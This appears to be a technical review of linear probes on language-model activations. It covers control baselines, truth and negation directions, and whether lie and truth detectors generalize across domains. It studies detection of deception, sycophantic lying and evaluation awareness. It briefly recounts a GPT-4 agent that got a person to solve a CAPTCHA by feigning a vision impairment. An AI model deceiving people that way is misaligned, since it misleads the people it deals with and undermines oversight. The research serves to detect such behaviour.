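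Comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one can show whether a hyperplane misses much of the available information. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear probes and small networks differed by at most 0.01 AUROC in all 12 comparisons. In the medical study, networks scored 0.037 higher on average. Differences this small are evidence that the linear probe isn't missing a large non-linear component. On some concepts, however, non-linear probes do much better.

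If the network clearly wins, the explanation is less certain because, as *Grounding Probes* points out, a multilayer probe can compute the target itself from other information in the activation. In the XOR example, a small network could combine the presence of "not" with the correctness of the underlying claim, even if the model never did so. A tie could also occur because both probes read the same accidental feature of the wording.

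### Random directions

Another check is to replace the fitted direction with random ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which studies whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. From 16 pairs of prompts, they computed a difference-in-means direction between talking to a real user and talking to an AI evaluator, then tested how well it separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, AUROC exceeded 0.7 in each of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Random directions gave about 0.5 at every layer.

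The random directions' scores varied little around 0.5. If the two sets of prompts had been so far apart that almost any direction separated them, the scores would have been scattered towards 0 and 1. The average would still have been about 0.5, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.8 has an opposite with 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either.

However, a fitted probe can easily beat a random direction. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each with variance 1, and the two groups' means differ by 3 in one entry and are equal in the rest. The best direction has an AUROC of 0.98. A random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along that entry, which gives an AUROC of about 0.51 or 0.49. Any moderately good probe will score far higher, whether it detects the intended concept or another difference between the texts.

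Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that a probe's results can be confounded by prompt format, which a comparison with random directions could not have revealed. A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from user chats classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chats as "evaluation". When Devbunova rewrote chats in the format of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as "evaluation" too. Training on both kinds of prompt in both formats reduced that figure to 7.2%. Heidari and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they built their direction from matched pairs, but their test prompts still differed in topic, style and length.

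### Untrained models

Running the whole analysis on a network with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the words and the architecture alone. Such a network has learned nothing about truth or blame, but it still turns different words into different activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which standard methods found responses to human emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. In the paper's equivalent test, a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with better than trivial held-out accuracy.

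An untrained model's score can replace 0.5 as the baseline. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a procedure for finding features in individual entries of the activations scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on randomly initialised copies. The paper attributes the score that remains without training to similarities between input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

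This check tests whether training matters at all if the researcher randomises every weight, but only whether the later layers add anything if the word vectors stay trained. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe still identified 96.3% of parts of speech, almost as many as on ELMo's second layer. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights, and a linear probe scored 38.8%, compared with 89.6% on the trained model. The trained word vectors probably explain much of the gap between 96.3% and 38.8%, though the models and data also differ in other ways.

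### Classifiers that see only the text

The strictest of these baselines for many concepts is a classifier that never sees the model. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rarer words more weight. If it predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe may be reading little more than vocabulary. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reported several baselines for a probe that distinguished ten emotions:

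| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF, text only | 54.6 |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe scores 53 points higher than it does with shuffled labels, but only 9 points higher than a classifier that uses word counts. Only the second comparison estimates what the model's layers contribute beyond its input.

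Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines, built from the question's wording and basic facts such as its subject and expected difficulty. The probe beat the baseline by at most 3 percentage points when predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, and that margin was within the variation between test folds. It beat the baseline by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, and by 16.3 points on the same task for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei also warns that margins of a couple of points can arise by chance, since the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four.

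Researchers can also write test texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires on 220 such queries. On the aspect that each query was designed to disguise, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers, including one based on sentence embeddings from a separate model.

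No text-only classifier is the uniquely correct baseline. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about the label that the text lacks, and a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes stating both a floor, which is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The result is then

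(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, where the floor and ceiling are known exactly. On familiar data, the probe's R², the share of the target's variance that it predicted, was 0.64. The floor was 0.01 and the ceiling 0.82, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them. On noisier data, R² fell to 0.40, but the floor was 0.09 and the ceiling only 0.47, so the probe recovered 82%. The score fell because the data was less informative, not because the representation was worse. Garg also estimated text-only floors for four well-known claims about language models, concerning geography, Othello boards, truth and users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

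Yu and colleagues combined several of these checks in their study of blame. They held out whole scenario types, shuffled the labels, fitted probes to 64 random combinations of the activation's entries, and trained a TF-IDF classifier on the stories. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near chance in all five models. The original probes generally did better than those fitted to the random combinations. That comparison tested how much information survives compression, so unlike a single random direction, the random combinations are not a chance baseline. In the three larger models, the original probes also beat the text classifier at most layers.

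However, Yu and colleagues' text classifier was given only the story, while their probe used activations taken after the model had written out its reasoning, just before it gave its verdict. If the model had already written that a character acted on purpose, the probe could have picked that up from the model's own words. Giving the text classifier the written reasoning as well would test this.

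## True and false statements

Truth became the standard test case for linear separability partly because it is easy to label. With an atlas, a researcher can write thousands of statements about cities and mark each one true or false, whereas people often disagree about whether a text is sarcastic or harmful. Researchers also have a practical reason to study truth. Language models sometimes output falsehoods when they have the information to avoid them, and a boundary between the activations of true and false statements might expose this. Marks and Tegmark cite an example from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which an agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a vision impairment, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot.

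In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a boundary between true and false statements without using labels. Azaria and Mitchell used labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects and trained probes on activations from Meta's OPT-6.7B, using five subjects for training and the sixth for testing. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure on Meta's LLaMA 30B and added a dataset about capitals. Accuracy was about 97% on capitals, which overlapped heavily with the cities dataset, and between 69% and 88% on the other six subjects. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of ten probes for each subject and layer. The probes were also neural networks with three hidden layers, so their success did not show that a hyperplane could separate true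 statements from false ones.

### The geometry of simple statements

Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and simpler statements with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Besides the statements about cities, they wrote translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They also negated the city statements and the translations. They used three messier datasets from earlier papers only for testing.

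Marks and Tegmark first plotted each dataset along its top two principal components. In the 13B and 70B models, the true and false statements in the simple datasets formed visibly separate clusters. Since this method doesn't use the labels, truth must have been among the largest sources of variation in these datasets. However, they had designed the datasets so that little else varied, and truth may not stand out like this in ordinary text.

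The direction that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so true statements of one kind lay on the same side as false statements of the other. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction. In one layer of the 13B model, the direction for city statements was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations, although the angle changed with depth. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a model can represent several features that correlate with truth. One candidate is the close association between a city and its country, which is a sign of truth only in the statements without "not".

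Some probes nevertheless transferred well. In the two larger models, probes fitted to both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three fitting methods Marks and Tegmark used. Shared vocabulary can hardly explain this, since number comparisons and translations have few words in common. Transfer was less consistent in the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise*, which used 18 datasets and the chat version of the 13B model. There, 36% of probes from middle and late layers achieved more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe fitted directly to the test dataset.

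### True or merely probable

Language models learn to predict text, so a "truth" probe might only detect how probable a statement is. The correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave each statement was 0.85 in the city dataset and 0.95 in the translation dataset. Negation reverses the relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. With negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations, so a probe that detected only probability would get most of them wrong.

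Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to distinguish probable from improbable text. They had an earlier LLaMA model generate 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text and ended each one with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Probes fitted to these texts were accurate on the translations but did worse than chance on datasets in which true statements tended to be improbable. Probability therefore cannot fully explain the success of the truth probes.

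It is harder to rule out that a probe detects a property closely related to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, so a probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online" would do as well on such data as one that detected truth. Marks and Tegmark accept this limitation. Their results concern a boundary between uncontroversial facts and falsehoods, and it is an open question which side an unpopular truth would fall on.

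### Making a model treat false statements as true

The next experiment tested whether the fitted directions affected the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third translation and the words "This statement is:". While the model processed the third translation, they added a probe's direction to its activations if the translation was false and subtracted it if the translation was true. They did this at the places where their earlier swaps had changed the answer. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

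The effect of the intervention is the share of the gap between true and false statements that it closes. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, a gap of 1.6. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.56, it closes 1.36 of that gap, an effect of 0.85. The table gives some of the results for translations.

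| Data used to fit the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
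| Both number comparisons | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction fitted only to statements about cities could make the 13B model treat most false translations much like true ones. The choice between the two fitting methods mattered a great deal in that model, even though their probes classified translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the two methods had much more similar effects.

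The last row makes the result harder to interpret because the direction for probable text had a large effect on the 13B model's answers, even though it came from a poor truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they noted that truth and probability are very strongly correlated in the translation dataset. Running the same intervention on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would better distinguish the effect of truth from that of probability.

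### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann had meanwhile found that truth probes failed on negated statements. They negated statements from two of Azaria and Mitchell's datasets, general science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the probes' accuracy across three late layers of LLaMA 30B.

| Test | Science (%) | Companies (%) |
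|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements, probe trained on other subjects | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated statements, probe trained on affirmative statements from other subjects | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negated statements, after adding their affirmative versions and negations from the other dataset to training | 53–60 | 57–63 |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. At 37% accuracy, the probe's labels tended to be the opposite of the correct ones, and swapping them would have given 63%. Contrast-consistent search, which Levinstein and Herrmann fitted to pairs of plain and negated statements, reached only 50–57%, usually because the probes had learned which statement contained the negation.

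Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the supervised probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave a more specific explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. The general truth direction does this whether or not the statements contain a negation. The polarity-sensitive direction swaps the sides for negated statements, so true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones. They found this pattern in versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B.

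### How a probe comes to read truth backwards

A small calculation shows how these two directions can produce the failure. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose activations carry t with strength a along one direction and the product t·p with strength b along another, at right angles to the first. (Here b is a strength, not the probe's constant term.) If nothing else varies, each activation has two entries:

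h = (a·t, b·t·p).

The product t·p is 1 when the claim is correct with any "not" removed. In the city dataset, this means that the city is in the named country, so one possibility is that the second entry represents Marks and Tegmark's "close association".

In affirmative statements p is 1, so the average true activation is (a, b) and the average false one is (−a, −b). The difference-in-means direction therefore points along w = (a, b). A negated statement has the activation (a·t, −b·t), and its score is

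w·h = a·(a·t) + b·(−b·t) = (a² − b²)t.

Affirmative statements separate along the direction (a, b) and negated ones along (a, −b). The probe classifies negated statements correctly if a is larger than b, gives them all a score of zero if the two are equal, and reverses them if b is larger. The same algebra reproduces the plots, with the two directions at right angles when a = b and opposite when a = 0.

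With a = 1 and b = 2, the four statements about Paris from the first section look like this:

| Statement | t | p | Activation | Score with (1, 2), from affirmative training | Score with (1, 0), from mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

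Training on all four statements fixes the problem. The two true activations, (1, 2) and (1, −2), average to (1, 0), and the two false ones average to (−1, 0), so the difference in means points along (1, 0), the general truth direction. A single hyperplane then separates all the true statements from all the false ones, so the two-dimensional account is compatible with linear separability. This requires a > 0. If a = 0, the model represents the claim and the "not" separately and never combines them, which is the case in the first section where no straight line separates true from false.

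The mixed probe is less accurate on affirmative statements because it ignores an entry that is informative about them. If each entry has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the probe trained on affirmative statements classifies 99% of them correctly but only 9% of negated ones, while the mixed probe classifies 84% of both correctly. Marks described a similar trade-off in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*. In Llama 2 13B, adding negated statements to the training data helped with other negated statements but usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse.

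A few negated examples may not be enough. If a share f of the training statements are affirmative, and half the statements of each polarity are true, the second entry of w shrinks from b to (2f − 1)b. The score of a negated statement becomes

[a² − (2f − 1)b²]t.

With a = 1 and b = 2, this has the right sign only if fewer than 62.5% of the training statements are affirmative. The last row of Levinstein and Herrmann's results used 550 negated statements about companies and about 16,000 affirmative statements, so only about 3% were negated. That imbalance might explain why adding the negated statements helped so little. The formula applies only loosely to their neural networks, which are trained to reduce errors and can be affected more by rare examples than a difference in means is.

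### A probe built on the two directions

Bürger and colleagues turned their account into a classifier called TTPD, for "training of truth and polarity direction". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the procedure. The researcher labels each training statement for truth and polarity and subtracts the average activation from each statement's activation. Least-squares regression on the truth labels gives one direction, and logistic regression on the polarity labels gives another. The classifier scores a new activation along both directions, then takes a weighted sum of the two scores plus a constant. Since a weighted sum of linear scores is also linear, TTPD is still a linear probe. The polarity score lets it correct for any overall difference in truth scores between negated and affirmative statements.

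Bürger and colleagues trained TTPD on simple statements, then tested it on 52 scenarios in which Llama 3 8B Instruct itself produced lies. A summary of *Truth is Universal* gives TTPD's accuracy as 95%, compared with 79% (±8 points) for logistic regression and 73% (±12 points) for contrast-consistent search. The published figures for TTPD are inconsistent, as the abstract on the conference website gives 82% for real-world lies.

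In the online discussion of the summary, a commenter asked whether the general truth direction was a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several narrower ones. A mixture could fail on a new kind of text, such as statements in French. The respondent conceded that the experiments could not rule this out, but noted that the direction transferred to new topics, new types of statement and different closing punctuation, which are only some of the ways texts can differ.

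### Which models pass the negation test

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that failures on negation are due more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic, such as animals or chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations of those statements. They repeated this for six topics and eight Llama models, and counted a topic as a success if AUROC on the negated statements exceeded 0.5.

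| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference in means, a support vector machine (which looks for the maximum-margin hyperplane) and a small neural network. From Llama 2 13B Chat upwards, the probes differed negligibly, which supports their argument that the model matters more than the probe. Mistral 7B, from another developer, performed about as well as the models that succeeded on four topics. All these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. If the trend has continued, those systems should pass the same tests easily, but the team tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

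Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, but the calculation above suggests a narrower conclusion. A probe trained on affirmative statements has an AUROC above 0.5 on negated ones exactly when a is larger than b. Failure therefore shows that the polarity-sensitive direction is stronger than the general one, but a general truth direction could still exist, and a probe trained on mixed data could find it. This seems to be the case for Llama 2 13B Chat, which failed on two of the six topics even though Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in it. The test is also easy to pass, since an AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success.

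When Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and refitted the four probes on statements about animals, AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

### Compound statements, questions and passages

Bao and colleagues next fitted probes to affirmative and negated statements on all six topics and tested them on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC exceeded 0.5 for every topic and probe, with lower scores for "or" on three topics. This is weak evidence that the model computes whether the whole sentence is true. In Marks and Tegmark's "and" dataset, each claim is true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, which makes half the sentences true. A probe that detected only whether the second claim was true would have an AUROC of 0.79 on such data. The figure is the same for their "or" dataset, in which each claim is true with probability 0.29.

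The same probes worked on question answering, although they were trained only on plain statements. One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and paired each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. AUROC was generally higher than for probes trained on MMLU. Adding example questions with answers to the prompt generally improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones, and the results were almost the same when three of the five examples had wrong answers. The probes thus seemed to respond to the correctness of the final answer rather than that of the earlier ones.

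In other tests, the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts. The probes generally also worked on questions about science passages, yes-or-no questions about short texts, and news summaries, some of which contained invented details. The first two tests cannot show whether a probe detects agreement with the passage or with what the model learned in training, because an answer that a factual passage supports is usually also true in the world. Tests using passages with deliberately false facts could distinguish between these possibilities.

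Finally, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter a model's answers. They sampled 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of these answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were correct. These figures imply that about four in five of the rejected answers were wrong and that the probe rejected only 7% of the correct answers, but also that it accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

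## Whether one truth direction holds across domains and kinds of lying

A probe trained on plain statements can filter a model's trivia answers only if roughly the same direction separates true from false in both. Researchers disagree about how widely such a direction generalizes. Some found that a boundary fitted to one task fails on another, and concluded that models represent several distinct kinds of truth. Others fitted a single boundary that works on almost everything they tested. They disagree partly because they use the word "truth" for different things they measure.

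### True statements and correct answers

Marks and Tegmark wrote their statements themselves, and the model only read them. Many later experiments have the model answer a question and then train a probe to predict whether the answer is correct. The question alone can then be a strong clue. If a model gets most questions about capital cities right and most questions about minor football leagues wrong, a probe could predict its errors fairly well just by detecting the subject. Lying is also different from being wrong. Researchers usually count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model asserts when the prompt doesn't push it to say otherwise, so an honest answer can be false.

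In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) fitted logistic regression to activations to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They used free-form answers from four Mistral and Meta models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to questions from ten datasets, and compared activations at several tokens. Prediction worked best at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, sentences with an ambiguous-looking pronoun, and arithmetic problems.

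| Token | Trivia | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The first row uses activations from before the model answers, so some of the signal probably reflects how likely the model is to get the question right. Only the improvement in the last row clearly depends on what the model wrote.

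In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B. They kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time, so that the question alone would not reveal whether an answer was correct. They then trained the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had used, and tested it on questions from a quiz website absent from its training data. Average accuracy was between 56% and 59% for every layer they tried in Llama 2, and much the same in OPT. They also tested written statements. When they replaced the random false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data with ones that were plausible to the model, accuracy at Llama 2's best layer fell from 83% to 77%.

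Activations probably contain more information about whether an answer is correct than the results on trivia answers suggest. A model is least certain about questions it gets right half the time, and Servedio and colleagues read the last token, where Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal. Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per question and used their probe to choose one. This substantially improved accuracy on trivia questions for which correct and wrong answers were about equally common, so the probe must have distinguished correct from wrong answers to the same question.

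### Error detectors on new tasks

Orgad and colleagues next trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. They scored each pair of datasets by AUROC or 1 minus AUROC, whichever was higher, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7. Under this rule no score can fall below 0.5, and most were above it. The team then compared the probes with a simpler measure of confidence, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens (a logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability). Probes trained on other datasets rarely did better than this measure. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film casts.

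Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness and no universal one. The comparison with logits supports a weaker conclusion, that an error detector trained on one task is of little practical use on a dissimilar one. A tie with logits does not show that a probe measures only confidence, because two methods can have the same AUROC while ranking different answers correctly.

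Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for the reason in the probes' weights. They used three models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each pair of probes, they computed the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. The highest cosine, above 0.7, was between the probes for two datasets of general questions, and probes also transferred well between those datasets.

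The team then fitted sparse probes, in which a penalty sets the weights on most activation entries to exactly zero. These were about as accurate as ordinary probes, but most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of the entries they used. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the six tasks' individual probes could match a probe trained on the remaining task, either. Azizian and colleagues concluded that each task has its own geometry of truth. The appropriate layer may also differ between tasks, since Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found truth directions in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

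### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right. On their account, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 Instruct, with statements of five types:

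- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as whether one claim follows from two others
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novel
- ethical, in which the model judges whether a described action is wrong

They added two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then asked each question again, adding a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular option. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. The controls used the same question and claimed expertise, but the user preferred the model's first answer and the model kept it. Llama switched to the user's answer in only 8.5% of cases.

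For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers supplied true and false statements as its responses. They counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods. This unusual definition helps show what a probe detects. A probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on this set, and one that detected whether the statement was what the user expected would have an AUROC of 1.

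Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 activations, averaged over each response's tokens. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out cases of the type it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

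A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. A single hyperplane can therefore nearly separate true from false, or honest from deceptive, in all of these sets, even though a probe trained on only one of them may fail on another.

### Why probes at right angles can agree

Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They attribute this to activations varying along relatively few directions. The data from Llama had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes can have completely different weights in the remaining dimensions with almost no effect on their scores.

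They therefore weight the cosine by how much the test data vary in each direction. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, the *covariance-weighted cosine* (they call it the Mahalanobis cosine) is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test cases, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

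Suppose the two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are at right angles. If the first entry of the activations has variance 25, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is

(25 − 1) / √(26 × 26) = 24/26 ≈ 0.92.

Four activations with these variances show what that means in practice.

| Activation | Score with (1, 1) | Score with (1, −1) |
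|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| (5, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (−5, 1) | −4 | −6 |
| (−5, −1) | −6 | −4 |

With a cut-off at zero, the two probes classify every case the same way. If the variances in the data were swapped, the same probes would have a weighted cosine of −0.92 and would disagree about every case. The angle between two probes is therefore not enough to determine whether they agree.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, a linear fit to the weighted cosines explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine also did better in simulations with five kinds of artificial data, where its R² was at least 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's was as low as 0.01.

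This close fit is less surprising given that the target domain's own probe ranks that domain's cases almost perfectly, so its scores nearly follow the labels. Any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with those scores must also rank the cases well. Calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target domain. Researchers can therefore use it to explain why a truth probe fails on sycophancy, but not to predict whether the probe will work on a kind of lie for which they have no labelled examples.

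Even so, the weighted cosine undermines the argument that perpendicular probes detect separate notions of truth. Ordinary cosines between Azizian and colleagues' probes accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much performance the probes lost on a new task (a correlation of 0.59). Their sparse probes are open to a similar objection. If two entries of the activation always rise and fall together, two sparse probes could each use a different one and give matching scores despite having no entries in common.

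Azizian and colleagues also found that adding the seven probes' weights gave a probe about as good as one trained on all seven tasks. They took this as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, reasoning that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But overlap causes interference only when the directions oppose each other. For example, adding seven identical probes would give a probe with the same direction and seven times the length.

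The failures of transfer are stronger evidence against a shared truth direction because they do not depend on these angles. They still do not rule out a shared direction that the training data did not identify, as the earlier calculation for negated statements showed.

### What joint training can and cannot recover

Training a probe on all domains together finds a boundary that works for all of them, but it may do so by combining unrelated directions. For example, true and false answers might have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in geography, but (0, 1) and (0, −1) in arithmetic. A geography probe with weights (1, 0) scores every arithmetic answer 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 1) separates true from false answers perfectly in both subjects, even though they share no truth direction. On a third subject whose true and false answers differed only in a third entry,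 this combined probe's AUROC would again be 0.5.

A better test of a shared direction is to train on several domains and test on a held-out one. Azizian and colleagues' probes did badly on this test, although a probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven separate ones. Results for lies were more encouraging. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used six datasets of lies and honest responses with the same 70-billion-parameter Llama as Ying and colleagues. Probes trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth gave a mean of 0.850. Much of the shortfall came from one dataset, in which the model denies knowledge that it has. Without it, the mean was 0.915.

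In Ying and colleagues' study, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth also works on the other four. The evidence for a direction common to truth and sycophancy is weaker, because it comes mainly from probes trained on both.

Expectation-inverted lying further complicates the idea of a general *truth* direction. The probe has to score false statements higher in most of the sets, but true statements higher in this one. If the activations represented truth in the same way under every prompt, no fixed set of weights could do both. Truth and the prompt would combine like the claim and the "not" in the first section, which no straight line could separate. The joint probe succeeds, so the activations must also contain something that depends on the statement and the prompt together, such as whether the statement is the kind the user asked for.

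Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to find both general and domain-specific truth directions. They first removed directions fitted to all the domains and then directions shared by groups of domains. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The directions left at the end were accurate on the domain they came from and close to chance on most others. In a second experiment, they erased one type of truth with LEACE and refitted the probes. Each probe still worked on its own domain but now transferred to only some of the others, which suggests that different groups of domains share different directions.

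The directions specific to one domain need not represent truth. Google's Gemini wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. If Gemini's false claims about fiction share a pattern of wording that its false claims about logic lack, a probe could rely on that pattern and would fail in every other domain. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) used the same projection method in *Caught in the Act* and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions for deception, depending on the model. However, the number of rounds is not a reliable count of directions, as the example of the two clouds showed.

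### Before and after post-training

Post-training may partly explain why truth probes miss sycophancy. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llamas. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The truth and sycophancy probes were also more similar in the base models. A smaller Llama showed the same pattern. Two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers penalized large probe weights much more strongly, so the size of the effect depends partly on how they fit the probe.

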